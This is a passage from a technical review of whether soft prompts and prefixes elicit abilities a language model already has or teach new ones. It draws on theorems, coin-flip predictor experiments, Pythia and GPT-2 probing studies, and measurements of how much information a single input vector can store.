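This follows from the formula for a prefix. The last token is the same in both examples, so its attention scores for the prompt are also the same. A prompt of any length therefore pulls both outputs towards the same point, p, and only the strength of the pull can differ.

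Suppose the attention output at the last token is (0, 0) in the first example and (0, 1) in the second. The rest of the layer is one-to-one, so each correct answer requires one particular attention output, say (1, 0) for the first example and (−1, 1) for the second. The first output therefore has to move right and the second left. But both move in the same horizontal direction, right if p lies to the right and left if p lies to the left. Adding a thousand vectors to the prompt changes where p is, but it still can't move the two outputs in opposite horizontal directions.

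Changing the weights easily avoids this limitation. Wang and colleagues built three such pairs of examples and trained prompts of increasing length on them. The error stopped falling beyond a certain prompt length. Training the layer's feed-forward part (which follows attention and processes each position separately) brought the error almost to zero, as did a small LoRA update.

Wang and colleagues have a weaker result for deeper transformers. If the output of every layer's attention and feed-forward parts changes by less than their input does, no prompt can make two different inputs give exactly the same output. This depends on a limit on the size of the prompt's vectors. When they trained a soft prompt for LLaMA-7B, its vectors kept growing until the training error levelled off, which they take as a sign that training was working against such a limit. The result matters less for classification,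 because two inputs can get the same label even if their output vectors differ slightly.

### From existence proofs to trained models

The universality theorems prove that some weights exist for which every function has a prompt. They don't establish whether this is true of the weights that training has already fixed in a particular model, such as T5 or Llama.

In the first version of their 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a transformer whose feed-forward layers contain a matrix of zeros and destroy all information about the input. No prefix can restore that information. They consider such weights an unlikely result of normal training, but the constructed universal weights are unlikely too. Trained models lie somewhere in between, and neither kind of proof shows where. As with Englert and Lazić's programs, gradient descent might also fail to find the right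 prompt, and the prompt might be too long to use.

The universal transformers still show that a soft prompt can succeed at a task for which the model has no latent ability. Inferring a latent ability in a real model therefore requires further evidence, such as how little information the prompt contains or what the model was trained to do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on prompting from the training tasks.

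### Attention patterns in large language models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute the importance of the one-layer theorem for modern models. They agree that prefix tuning works poorly there, and note that LoRA has largely replaced it. They trained several methods on a single example per class, with these test accuracies in per cent for LLaMA2-7B-Chat:

| Task | Classes | Prefix tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
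|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in comments | 28 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 |
| Topics of encyclopedia abstracts | 14 | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| Questions about dates | 6 | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 |

On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prefix tuning scored 6 to 9 points below LoRA. Training settings may explain part of the gap. The paper gives a constant learning rate of 0.00002 and 4,000 steps, and if the prefixes were also trained with these settings, each number in them could have changed by only about 0.08.

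*PrefixMemory-Tuning* disputes that prefixes fail because they can't alter attention patterns. If that were the cause, the pattern among the real tokens should look the same with and without a prefix. The paper reports that it changed markedly in the last layer for one text from each of two datasets. The comparison left out the prefix positions and rescaled the remaining attention weights to add up to 1.

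This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a single layer whose input is unchanged. Prefixes in earlier layers change the input to the last layer, so attention there can shift, as it did in the second layer of the "not good" example. The place to test the theorem is the first layer, where Petrov and colleagues found that a prefix on LLaMA left the relative attention among real tokens unchanged. The heatmaps are evidence against the broader claim that prefix tuning fails in deep models because attention patterns stay fixed, but they don't show that prefixes can produce whatever pattern a task needs.

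*PrefixMemory-Tuning* compares the internal representations of adapted and original versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layer 18, using a similarity score where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. LoRA scored 0.998, even though it changes the weights. Prefixes leave the weights unchanged but scored lower: 0.880 with 16 vectors, 0.824 with 32 and 0.796 with 64. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps working much as it did before.

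*PrefixMemory-Tuning* favors the explanation that the prefix and the text compete for the same attention, which forces a trade-off between them. If all attention scores are equal, a prefix of 32 vectors takes half the attention when the text has 32 tokens but only 3% when it has 1,000. Training can raise the prefix's scores to compensate, but a prefix that takes half the attention with 1,000 tokens of text would take 97% with 32, and the model would hardly respond to the text.

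The proposed remedy takes the learned part out of the competition for attention. It leaves the original attention output unchanged and adds a term computed from the current token with a trained matrix. This method outperformed LoRA on all three tasks with both models. However, the learned part is no longer an input. It consists of about 17 million trained values inside LLaMA2's attention layers, and their effect varies with each token, so the method's success is weak evidence about what a prefix can bring out.

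### Prompts made of real words

Recent theory also covers hard prompts, which consist of ordinary tokens. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) contrast them with soft prompts, which earlier proofs showed can make a suitable transformer memorise any finite dataset. They prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers using hard prompts of limited length.

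A counting argument shows why we should expect such a limit. A prompt of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 2¹⁵⁰ forms. A thousand yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys, so these prompts can make any one model produce only a tiny fraction of them.

Yu and colleagues prove that prompts much shorter than the required answers usually don't help, because they have little influence on the later parts of the output. With prompts much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token, similar to what happens in the attention formula when α is close to 1. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task can avoid both problems. For a prompt's performance to carry over to new questions, the number of examples must also grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

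Finding a good hard prompt can be very difficult. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt of limited length reaches a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof concerns the worst case, and the search may be easier for real models, but a failed search is weak evidence that no prompt would have worked.

A successful hard prompt is better evidence of a latent ability than a soft prompt of the same length. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most about 1,500 bits, while a hundred soft vectors for the largest T5, stored at 16 bits per number, take 6.6 million. A short text prompt therefore has far less room to hold an ability learned from the experimenter's examples.

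## Coin-flip predictors whose training tasks are known

We can't tell whether a prompt brought out an ability or supplied it without knowing what the model learned in training, and nobody knows this in full for a large language model. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore trained small networks only on coin flips. Each training task was a coin with some bias, meaning a fixed probability of heads. Probability theory gives the best possible predictions for such data, so they could compare each prompted network with a known optimum.

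### Training on random coins

Each training sequence consisted of 100 flips of a new simulated coin, with a bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network had to give a probability for each flip after seeing the earlier ones, without being told the bias. Training lasted 1,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 25.6 million flips.

The best strategy for these sequences is a formula called Laplace's rule. After h heads in n flips,

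probability of heads = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

The predicted probability of heads is 1/2 before the first flip and 2/3 after one head, and it approaches the observed proportion of heads as the flips accumulate. A well-trained network's weights therefore contain a procedure for learning about any coin, but no information favouring a particular coin.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) sets out the theory behind this. If a network is flexible enough and training succeeds, minimising its prediction error over many randomly drawn tasks should make it a Bayesian predictor, which weighs every possible task by how well it explains the data so far. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) reports that trained and ideal systems behaved alike and that one could approximately simulate the other. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on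 Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) reports similar results for sequences whose statistics change without warning.

The coin experiments used a Transformer with a single attention layer of four heads and an LSTM, which reads the flips one at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Both networks were 128 units wide.

The trained networks had two target tasks. In the first, every sequence came from a coin with a bias of 0.2. In the second, each sequence came entirely from one of two equally likely coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the network wasn't given the coin's identity.

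### A prompt as evidence

A Bayesian predictor starts with a probability distribution over the possible biases, called the prior. Here the prior is flat. After h heads and t tails, the probability density of a bias τ is proportional to

τ^h × (1 − τ)^t

This is a Beta distribution with parameters h + 1 and t + 1, and its mean is the prediction that Laplace's rule gives.

After a prompt of one head and five tails, the distribution peaks at 1/6 and the prediction is 2/8, or 0.25. The prompt also makes the predictor less responsive to new flips. Another head raises the prediction to 0.33, whereas without the prompt a head would raise it from 0.5 to 0.67. After a prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails, another head raises the prediction only from 0.206 to 0.214. For a coin with a known bias of 0.2, the ideal predictor predicts 0.2 after every flip, and longer prompts bring the predictions closer to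 that.

Genewein and colleagues generalise this to any single task that had some probability in training. A long enough prompt of ordinary tokens can concentrate an ideal predictor's distribution on that task. The exact task need not have appeared, so a coin bias of 0.2 qualifies even if the computer never drew that number.

The two-coin mixture requires a distribution over the bias τ with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. No sequence of flips can produce one from a flat prior, because the posterior after h heads and t tails is proportional to τ^h × (1 − τ)^t, which has a single peak at the observed proportion of heads. For example, three heads and three tails put the peak at 0.5, which is neither coin's bias.

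The ideal prediction for the mixture depends on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, while Laplace's rule depends on their proportion, however many extra flips are put in front. Suppose a sequence begins with six heads and four tails. Each head makes the 0.8 coin four times as likely relative to the other, and each tail does the reverse, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the 0.8 coin and the ideal prediction is 0.76. Laplace's rule gives 0.58. Putting three heads and three tails in front changes that to 0.56, which is further from the ideal.

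This result depends on the prior. If training had used only biases below 1/3 or above 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would have left both groups plausible. Genewein and colleagues also consider an idealised predictor that covers every computable distribution. The right prompt could make it approximate any of them, including the two-coin mixture. One way is to prompt it with longer and longer samples from the target distribution. For the mixture, it could infer from these samples that each new sequence comes from one of the two coins. Such prompts may have to be very long, and whether short ones would work is an open problem.

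A prompt usually narrows the distribution, but an unusual one can widen it. For example, a predictor might start out 99% sure that a coin is fair and give a 1% chance that it always lands tails. After seven tails in a row, it would raise that 1% to about 56%, so it would be far less certain than before about which kind of coin it was seeing.

The best prompt may not resemble the target. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025), a companion paper, considers a predictor trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.7. The best prompt for making it predict 70% heads is all heads. Ten heads favour the 0.7 coin by about 276,000 to 1, compared with about 340 to 1 for seven heads and three tails. An experimenter who didn't know the training data would probably try seven heads and three tails first. An unintuitive prompt is therefore not evidence that prompting does more than select a task from training.

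### What six flips can achieve

Genewein and colleagues measure performance by cumulative regret. This is the total error, measured by −log(probability given to the actual flip), minus the error of a predictor that knows which coin is in use. The formulas above give exact values for an ideal Bayesian predictor. Over 50 flips, the average regret in bits is:

| Prompt | Coin with bias 0.2 | Two-coin mixture |
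|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Six tails | 1.30 | 6.49 |
| One head, five tails | 0.82 | 4.27 |
| Three heads, three tails | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Best possible predictor | 0 | 1.00 |

The last row isn't zero for the mixture because even the best predictor has to infer which coin it faces, which adds one bit of regret. For the single coin, the best six-flip prompt removes about three-fifths of the regret. For the mixture, the ideal predictor does worse with any six-flip prompt than with no prompt.

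### Soft prompts against weight tuning

In the main experiments each prefix had six positions, and Genewein and colleagues compared four ways of filling them. The first tried all 64 sequences of heads and tails, which corresponds to searching for a prompt made of real words. The second allowed blends, such as 30% heads and 70% tails. The third allowed any two numbers in each position, for 12 trained numbers in total. The fourth was soft prompting as Lester and colleagues do it, with vectors placed after the embedding, the layer that turns each flip into 128 numbers. The six vectors contained 768 trained numbers.

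They also tuned weights by training the whole network, the embedding, the output layer, or the embedding and output layer together. For the Transformer, they also used LoRA on the attention layer.

Genewein and colleagues ran each method except the exhaustive search for 1,000 training steps, using batches of 256 50-flip sequences from the target task. They repeated the tuning ten times and tested the results on 2,048 new sequences of 200 flips. They compared median regrets across the repetitions.

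| Method | One coin | Two-coin mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and tails, best of 64 | short of optimal | short of optimal |
| Blends of heads and tails | short of optimal | short of optimal |
| Unrestricted numbers before the embedding | short of optimal | short of optimal |
| Soft prompt | optimal | better than no prompt, but short of optimal |
| Weight tuning | optimal with several methods | optimal with full tuning, with LoRA on the Transformer, and with two of the three embedding and output variants on the LSTM |

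On the single coin, a soft prompt brought both kinds of network to practically zero regret, the optimum. An ideal predictor prompted with the best six flips would still have a regret of 0.82 bits. Performance held up well beyond the 50 flips used in tuning, with only minor losses by 200.

Genewein and colleagues interpret this as steering a Bayesian predictor through its internal state. But the ideal answer for the single coin is always 0.2, so a simpler explanation is also possible. The soft prompt might act like a very large sample of flips, which would use the learning procedure in the weights. Or it might take so much of the network's attention that the real flips hardly matter, which would bypass that procedure. Both would produce the same predictions and therefore the same regret. So even when the training tasks are known and the target is one of them, reaching the optimum doesn't prove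 that the prompt used what the network had learned.

On the mixture, no prefix reached the optimum with either network, but weight tuning did. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the difference. On the LSTM, at least one successful variant trained only the embedding, only the output layer, or just those two layers, which together have 512 parameters, fewer than the soft prompt's 768. Lengthening the soft prompt to 25 vectors, or 3,200 parameters, helped only slightly.

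The network had the necessary information despite the failure. One can calculate the number of heads and tails from the prediction of Laplace's rule and the number of flips so far, and then use those counts to calculate the ideal prediction for the mixture. A network that follows the rule has therefore already done the counting and lacks only the last step, converting the counts to the right probability. A small change to the weights evidently supplied that step, which a prefix could not do. An experimenter who used only soft prompts would have underestimated how close the network was to the target task.

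The Bayesian account predicts this failure for prompts made of flips, but it doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, whose vectors don't correspond to any possible flip. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their result as evidence that the limit matters anyway. A stricter test would change only the training data. If training used only biases below 1/3 or above 2/3, a long balanced prompt would push an ideal predictor towards an equal mixture of 1/3 and 2/3. If soft prompts reached that mixture after this training but not after training on all biases, the prior would be the likely cause of the failure. If they failed in both cases, the cause would more likely be the architecture or the tuning.

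According to the theory, prompts also can't reach a target task that requires behaviour unlike anything in training. A strictly alternating sequence of heads and tails would be an example, since Laplace's rule ignores the order of flips and would keep predicting about 0.5. This agrees with the limits that Petrov and colleagues found for prefixes, but the coin experiments didn't test it.

### Soft prompts on untrained networks

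Genewein and colleagues then repeated the tuning on networks with random weights. The targets were the two-coin mixture and the original training task, in which each sequence comes from a new coin of random bias. A constant prediction does poorly on both. Always predicting 0.5 gives a regret of about 13.9 bits over 50 flips on either task, compared with 1.0 bit for the best predictor on the mixture and 2.3 bits for Laplace's rule on random coins.

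On both tasks, a soft prompt of six vectors brought the random Transformer close to the best possible predictor, though a gap remained. Increasing the length to 25 vectors made little difference. LoRA was also very effective. The other prefixes, made of actual flips, blends or unrestricted numbers before the embedding, were all ineffective.

The random Transformer's weights were never trained, so its ability to predict coin flips can't have come from them being trained. By the definitions used for image classifiers with random weights, this is new learning. The information came from the 256,000 target sequences used in tuning, which contain 12.8 million flips, half as many as the original training. Tuning stored that information in 768 numbers at the input, and the architecture provided the rest of what was needed to predict flips. Unlike the prompts in the proofs about universal transformers,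 this one came from ordinary training and worked on weights that nobody had designed for it.

Attention may be part of the explanation, because it suits this task. If a random attention layer gives similar weight to all earlier flips, its output is roughly their average, which contains the proportion of heads. Laplace's rule gives the same proportion after adding one head and one tail. But the later layers are also random and would not normally turn that proportion into the right probability. The soft prompt presumably shifts their units into a range where the layers do compute it, much as Englert and Lazić's programs shift the units of random image classifiers. Ordinary flips give far less control over those shifts.

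Soft prompts had very little effect on the random LSTM, although the two architectures had behaved much alike after training. An LSTM has no built-in average over the past. If its random weights let half of the memory survive each step, less than 0.1% of a prefix's influence would remain after ten flips. Prompt tuning was also very slow and may not have finished, though Genewein and colleagues doubt that more tuning would have changed the result. Tuning the LSTM's weights worked much better. As with the random image classifiers, the outcome depended heavily on the architecture.

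The random Transformer's performance deteriorated rapidly after the 50 flips used in tuning, while the trained networks with a soft prompt for the single coin lost little up to 200. This suggests a possible way to tell a procedure learned in training from one assembled by the prompt, since the learned one might carry over better to longer sequences. But the tasks differ, and a constant answer is easier to maintain than a running estimate. Testing both kinds of network on the same task would be a fairer comparison.

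The random Transformer fell slightly short of the optimum on random coins, even though it had no trained prior to limit it. A small shortfall on the mixture therefore doesn't by itself show that a prompt has reached a Bayesian limit.

### From coins to language

Genewein and colleagues chose a setting simple enough to run on a single graphics processor in under six hours. They argue that limits which appear even for ideal predictors should hold at any scale. The mathematics does hold at any scale, but each limit depends on a condition on the prior. A flat prior over coin biases rules out two-peaked distributions, whereas a language model has been trained on text about many kinds of random process. Describing the two coins to such a model in words, or showing it several complete sequences, may well get it to treat the next sequence as coming from either coin. The failure on the mixture therefore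 doesn't imply that soft prompts for language models fail on mixtures of tasks.

Real language models resemble Bayesian predictors to some extent. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave them sequences of biased coin flips and found that they broadly updated as the theory predicts, but often started from badly calibrated priors. Flips in the prompt also affected their predictions more than explicit statements about the coin's bias. But nobody can write down a language model's prior over all tasks, so we can't use the theory to predict which targets a prompt will reach. Genewein and colleagues accept that at this scale it may be hard even to decide whether a task is new.

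The advantage of soft prompts over other prefixes may not carry over to language models in the same form. A flip has only two values and the embedding turns it into 128 numbers, so a vector placed after the embedding has far more freedom than one placed before it. In a language model, the vocabulary is usually larger than the embedding. Genewein and colleagues reportedly found that cutting the embedding to four numbers removed most of soft prompts' advantage over unrestricted inputs. They also reportedly got the same qualitative results with two layers of 256 units, which is some evidence that the findings don't depend on using a single layer, though that network is still tiny.

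The result for random Transformers shows what might happen in language models, but it doesn't provide an estimate for them. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas) studied what random networks can learn when only their embedding layers are trained, and Genewein and colleagues expect soft prompts to do only slightly worse on its algorithmic tasks. Predicting a coin requires little more than counting, and the coin experiments had practically unlimited tuning data. A soft prompt trained on a few hundred examples has much less information to draw on, and no one has shown that it could make a random network answer questions in English. Still, the coin experiments give a concrete reason to run the untrained-network control before crediting a language model with a skill that amounts to counting or averaging over the text.

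## Soft prompts used to measure what a language model can do

Some people who evaluate large language models use soft prompts to find out what a model can do. They don't know exactly what the model was trained on, whereas Genewein and colleagues knew this for their coin-flip networks. Nordby uses soft prompts to measure abilities that a model already has. *Skill Neologisms* trains soft vectors on frozen models in nearly the same way, but describes the result as acquiring new skills. Which description fits each case depends on how much information the vectors supply, and what kind.

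### Conditional distance

Nordby measures how far a model is from a behaviour by counting vectors. The conditional distance is the smallest number of soft-prompt vectors that brings the loss on a task down to a chosen threshold. A behaviour that needs one vector is natural to the model, and one that needs many is distant. Where no threshold suggests itself, Nordby looks for saturation, the point at which further vectors hardly lower the loss. (The paper's formula for saturation subtracts the two losses in the wrong order, so it would report saturation whenever an extra vector helped.)

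Most of the experiments used three small models from the Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The table gives the 160-million-parameter model's loss for each number of vectors. The loss is the average of −ln(probability of the correct token), so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69.

| Task | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue ordinary text | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
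| Repeat a one-token string | 23.5 | 0.177 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 16.3 | 4.04 | 1.92 | 0.370 | 0.004 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 22.1 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 9.41 | 8.51 |
| Find a path on an 8-by-8 board | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.611 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

On ordinary text the prompts didn't help at all, as Nordby expected, because the model had already trained on exactly this task and data. This supports the elicitation reading, since training a soft prompt on about 15 million tokens did not add to the model's general language ability.

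The repetition task separates what the weights contribute from what the prompt contributes. The weights supply a mechanism for repeating things, which language models commonly develop. But the model had to break off from an arbitrary web text and start repeating a particular phrase, such as "meowster jones", that the text didn't contain, so the phrase must have come from the prompt.

The losses without a prompt are a poor baseline because the model has no information about the task. Spreading probability evenly over Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, less than half of the 22.1 in the fourth row. One vector lowered that model's loss to about 10.8. Even the largest Pythia model still had a loss of 7.10 with 64 vectors, and Nordby suspects that the prompts may just have pushed the models towards common tokens.

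In pathfinding, much of the gain could come from learning the answer format. Answers use only six letters, which stand for the four directions, "done" and "unsolvable". If each letter is one token, a model that gave each of the six a probability of one sixth would have a loss of 1.79. The drop from 3.80 to 1.79 is more than 60% of the full drop from 3.80 to 0.593.

The pathfinding and chess prompts also varied from example to example, because small trained networks produced the vectors from facts about each example. The chess networks used the players' ratings. The pathfinding networks used the numbers of wasted and invalid moves in the answer, so the prompt gave the model information about the answer it was supposed to find. Each vector had its own network with 128 hidden units. For the longest chess prompt, 1,024 vectors on the smallest Pythia model, the output layers of these networks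 together had about 67 million weights, nearly as many as the model itself.

Chess loss kept falling as the soft prompt grew to about 512 vectors on the smallest model and 1,024 on the 160-million-parameter model, where it reached 0.910. But even the best prompted model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that the models probably have no significant latent ability to play chess, only many components that a prompt can reuse to imitate surface features such as the notation.

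One experiment compared the original TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, with a version later trained into a chatbot. The chatbot was slightly worse at predicting web text, with a loss of 2.334 against 2.310. When each model was given a soft prompt of 64 vectors, the losses fell to 2.294 and 2.285 respectively, so the gap shrank by almost two-thirds. Both prompts were the same length, so fitting the new text can't by itself explain the smaller gap. Elicitation is the natural explanation, because the chatbot was trained from a model that already had this ability.

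Nordby lists several confounders. Training is sensitive to its settings, longer prompts take longer to train, and a difference between datasets can look like a difference in ability. Most runs stopped before the loss had levelled off, so the results can be misleading. For example, when the largest Pythia model repeated a five-token string, the loss was 1.56 with 4 vectors and 1.40 with 16, which looks like saturation, but it fell to 0.024 with 64.

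The experiments compare prompt lengths, model sizes and unprompted models, but they don't include networks with random weights or tasks with arbitrary answers. Without those controls, we can't tell how much of the drop in loss comes from Pythia's training and how much comes from training the prompt.

### A prefix on a random GPT-2

Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran both controls in an earlier paper, *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which examined what GPT-2 had learned about grammar and meaning. Researchers usually study this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. But a probe that labels nouns and verbs correctly may have learned to do so from its own training, so its success doesn't show what the model had learned.

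Li and colleagues replaced the probe with a learned prefix. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word or phrase in question, and it had to choose among new symbols that stood for the labels. The vectors for these symbols were random and fixed, so the labelled examples could influence only the prefix. The prefix had 200 positions for three of the tasks and 20 for the other two. In the table, accuracies are in per cent and the probe is a two-layer network.

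| Task | Always guess the most common label | Prefix, trained GPT-2 | Prefix, random GPT-2 | Probe, trained GPT-2 | Probe, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.6 | 94.3 | 13.1 | 94.0 | 47.9 |
| Type of phrase | 35.7 | 86.7 | 36.0 | 82.1 | 45.2 |
| Type of name | 15.9 | 93.8 | 15.9 | 88.4 | 35.9 |
| Role in the sentence | 33.4 | 85.5 | 33.4 | 84.1 | 53.1 |
| Same referent or not | 78.3 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 87.1 | 78.3 |

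On the random network, the prefix learned little more than which label was most common, while the probe did considerably better on four tasks. The prefix beat the probe every time on the trained network. Li and colleagues conclude that a prefix learns much less of the task by itself than a probe does, and that the prefix's success therefore reflects what GPT-2 had learned.

Their second control suggests the opposite. They assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, so that "river" might always count as a preposition, and trained the prefix on these made-up labels. On the trained GPT-2, the prefix reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 6.6% for always guessing the most common label. The two-layer probe reached 69.6%, and a simpler linear probe reached 48.8%.

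The words were paired with labels at random, so GPT-2's weights can't have contained the pairing, and the prefix must have learned it from the examples. Li and colleagues reply that the same prefix method got only 7.7% on the GPT-2 with random weights, so success on the made-up task also depends on the model's representations. The prefix does need a network that can recognise a word and connect it with a label, and the trained GPT-2 provided that. But the prefix still had to learn the label for each word, so the 7.7% result doesn't show that it learned little.

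The two controls therefore measure different things. Testing a prefix on a network with random weights doesn't show how much a learned input can add to a trained model, because the trained model may be far easier to program. A prefix that fails completely on the random network can still add something new to the trained one.

The same prefix got 94.3% with the real parts of speech. The 20-point difference doesn't measure GPT-2's contribution, because with real labels the prefix may not need a dictionary at all. The other tasks have no made-up versions, so we don't know how much a prefix could have supplied there.

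### Soft vectors that add skills

The vectors in *Skill Neologisms* work like new words that name a skill in a prompt, and a user can combine them with other instructions. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on seven operations on strings of digits: sorting in either direction, adding or subtracting 1, reversing, replacing odd digits with 1 and even digits with 0, and leaving the string alone. The model also learned to apply up to three of them in a row.

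The weights were then frozen, and sets of 20 vectors were trained on two further operations, with 100,000 examples for each. SHIFT moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. INV-POL replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, so 472 becomes 101. Accuracy was almost perfect on the kinds of two-operation combinations that had appeared in training.

The vectors may have elicited INV-POL rather than taught it, because INV-POL gives the same result as adding 1 to each digit, with 9 becoming 0, and then applying the old odd-even rule. Adding 1 turns odd digits into even ones and even digits into odd ones, so 472 becomes 583 and then 101. The model had already learned both steps and how to chain them, and specifying an ordered pair from seven operations takes only 5.6 bits.

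SHIFT is a better candidate for new learning, because no combination of the seven operations can rotate a string of three or more digits. But Qwen was pretrained on text and may well have learned to rotate lists from it. Repeating the experiment on a network trained from random weights on only the seven operations would rule this out.

*Skill Neologisms* also tested each new skill together with an old one that was missing from the vectors' training examples. Average accuracy was 85% for INV-POL and 72% for SHIFT. LoRA, which trained about 2.9 million numbers compared with 17,920 for the vectors, did just as well on familiar combinations but worst on these unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations also fell when prompts were longer than 20 vectors. Good performance on these combinations is some evidence that the vectors use the model's own skills, because they were not trained on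 examples of them.

SHIFT's results with sorting are weaker than its average, at 52% for ascending order and 46% for descending. In half of these tests the sort comes last, so the answer is the same whether or not the model shifted the digits first. These scores are therefore poor evidence that the model could combine the two operations.

The paper also reports tests of existing words on four larger models, each given three examples of a logical operation. Adding the name "XOR" to the examples raised accuracy substantially, but adding "XNOR", the much rarer name of the opposite operation, did not. An ordinary word can bring out a procedure only if the model's training connected the two, whereas a soft vector gets part of its meaning from the examples the experimenter uses to train it.

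*Skill Neologisms* claims that the target task must lie close to the pretraining data, based on work by Petrov and Genewein and their colleagues. Its own experiments don't vary this distance. Both new digit operations are close to the old ones, so their success is consistent with the claim but hardly tests it.

### How much one vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much text soft inputs can store. For each text, they placed one vector in front of a frozen model and trained the vector until the model reproduced the text. They used passages from old books and from fan fiction published after the models' release, as well as random sequences of dictionary words.

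They measured the vector's contribution as how many fewer bits the model needs to encode the text with it than without it. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) uses the same quantity, code length saved, to measure the value of any context, so that examples in a prompt and fine-tuning can be compared on the same scale.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Longest book text, tokens | Longest random text, tokens | Bits gained on random text | Bits per number |
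|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 501 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,265 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,541 | 1.11 |

A text counted as reproduced if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens, each time given the correct preceding tokens. In the Llama models, the gain in bits was about the same for books, fan fiction and random words. Book passages could be longer only because the models can guess part of ordinary prose without help.

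A model can't have learned a random list of words before the list was generated. When Llama recites such a list, the words come from the input vector, and the weights supply the ability to decode it. Unchanged weights and a small input therefore don't show that the model already had what it produces.

Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Sixteen vectors on Llama-3.2-1B held 7,168 tokens, or 88% of sixteen times the single-vector capacity. Each number in the vectors takes up 16 bits but carried only about one bit of information. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, roughly twice what each number in the soft prompt held.

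These measurements also cast doubt on using the number of vectors to measure a model's distance from a task. One vector holds about nine times as many bits in Llama-3.1-8B as in Pythia-160M, so a large model can appear closer to a task just because each of its vectors holds more information. This difference is small between the two larger Pythia models that Nordby used. Training the prompts is a bigger problem in Nordby's work. In Pythia-160M, Kuratov and colleagues stored 80 tokens in one vector, but Nordby needed more than 16 vectors to get a nine-token phrase repeated reliably. Nordby's prompts had to work after any text, which is harder, but limited capacity can't be the reason they had to be so long.

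### Parameters, labels and information

Comparing a learned input with the task requires several different counts. The 2018 program for reading digits had 265,851 numbers. The 60,000 MNIST training labels carry at most

60,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 199,000 bits

A soft prompt of 20 vectors for a model of width 4,096 has

20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers

At the 1.11 bits per number measured in Llama-3.1-8B, such a prompt could hold about 90,000 bits, enough to store a little under half of the MNIST labels. The five-vector prompt for the largest T5 has a nominal capacity of more than 600,000 bits, but it would hold about 23,000 if it stored as many bits per number as Llama's.

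These are all upper limits, and a task may need far less. Blier and Ollivier calculated how many bits it takes to send the MNIST labels to someone who already has the pictures (*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, 2018). The sender and receiver train identical networks on the labels sent so far and use the networks' predictions to shorten the next message. This took 4,100 bits in total, about 2% of the 199,000 needed without compression, and the resulting network classified 99.5% of test digits correctly.

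So the labels needed to teach a network to read digits from scratch contain less information than one Llama-3.1-8B vector can store, which means even a very small learned input can hold everything the labels teach. This doesn't mean such a vector would make Llama read digits, because the calculation counts only the labels, and the network's learning also depends heavily on its architecture and the images.

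The number of trained values also doesn't determine what kind of information they contain. Ten bits can elicit a skill by selecting one of 1,024 that a model already has, but they can also store the answers to ten yes-or-no questions that the model can't answer, which isn't elicitation.

Accuracy on new examples doesn't show that the model already knew the task, only that the prompt did more than memorise its training examples. The prompt can learn a general rule from those examples, and the rule will also work on new ones. With the made-up parts of speech, for example, the prefix passed a test on new sentences because most of their words had also appeared in training, with the same random labels.

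A dictionary that stores labels for the thousand most common English words could explain most of the 74.5% accuracy on that test, because those words make up very roughly 70% of running text. The test had 48 labels, so each word's label takes 5.6 bits and the whole dictionary takes about 5,600 bits.

### Measuring elicitation by information

Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model learns from its training data that also helps on new data, instead of counting parameters. They call this excess description length. Their theory predicts that in elicitation, each further example adds less as the dataset grows, because the first few are enough to determine which existing skill to use. In teaching, it predicts that the contribution per example can rise for a while, since a model may need to see many parts of a task before it can do any of it well.

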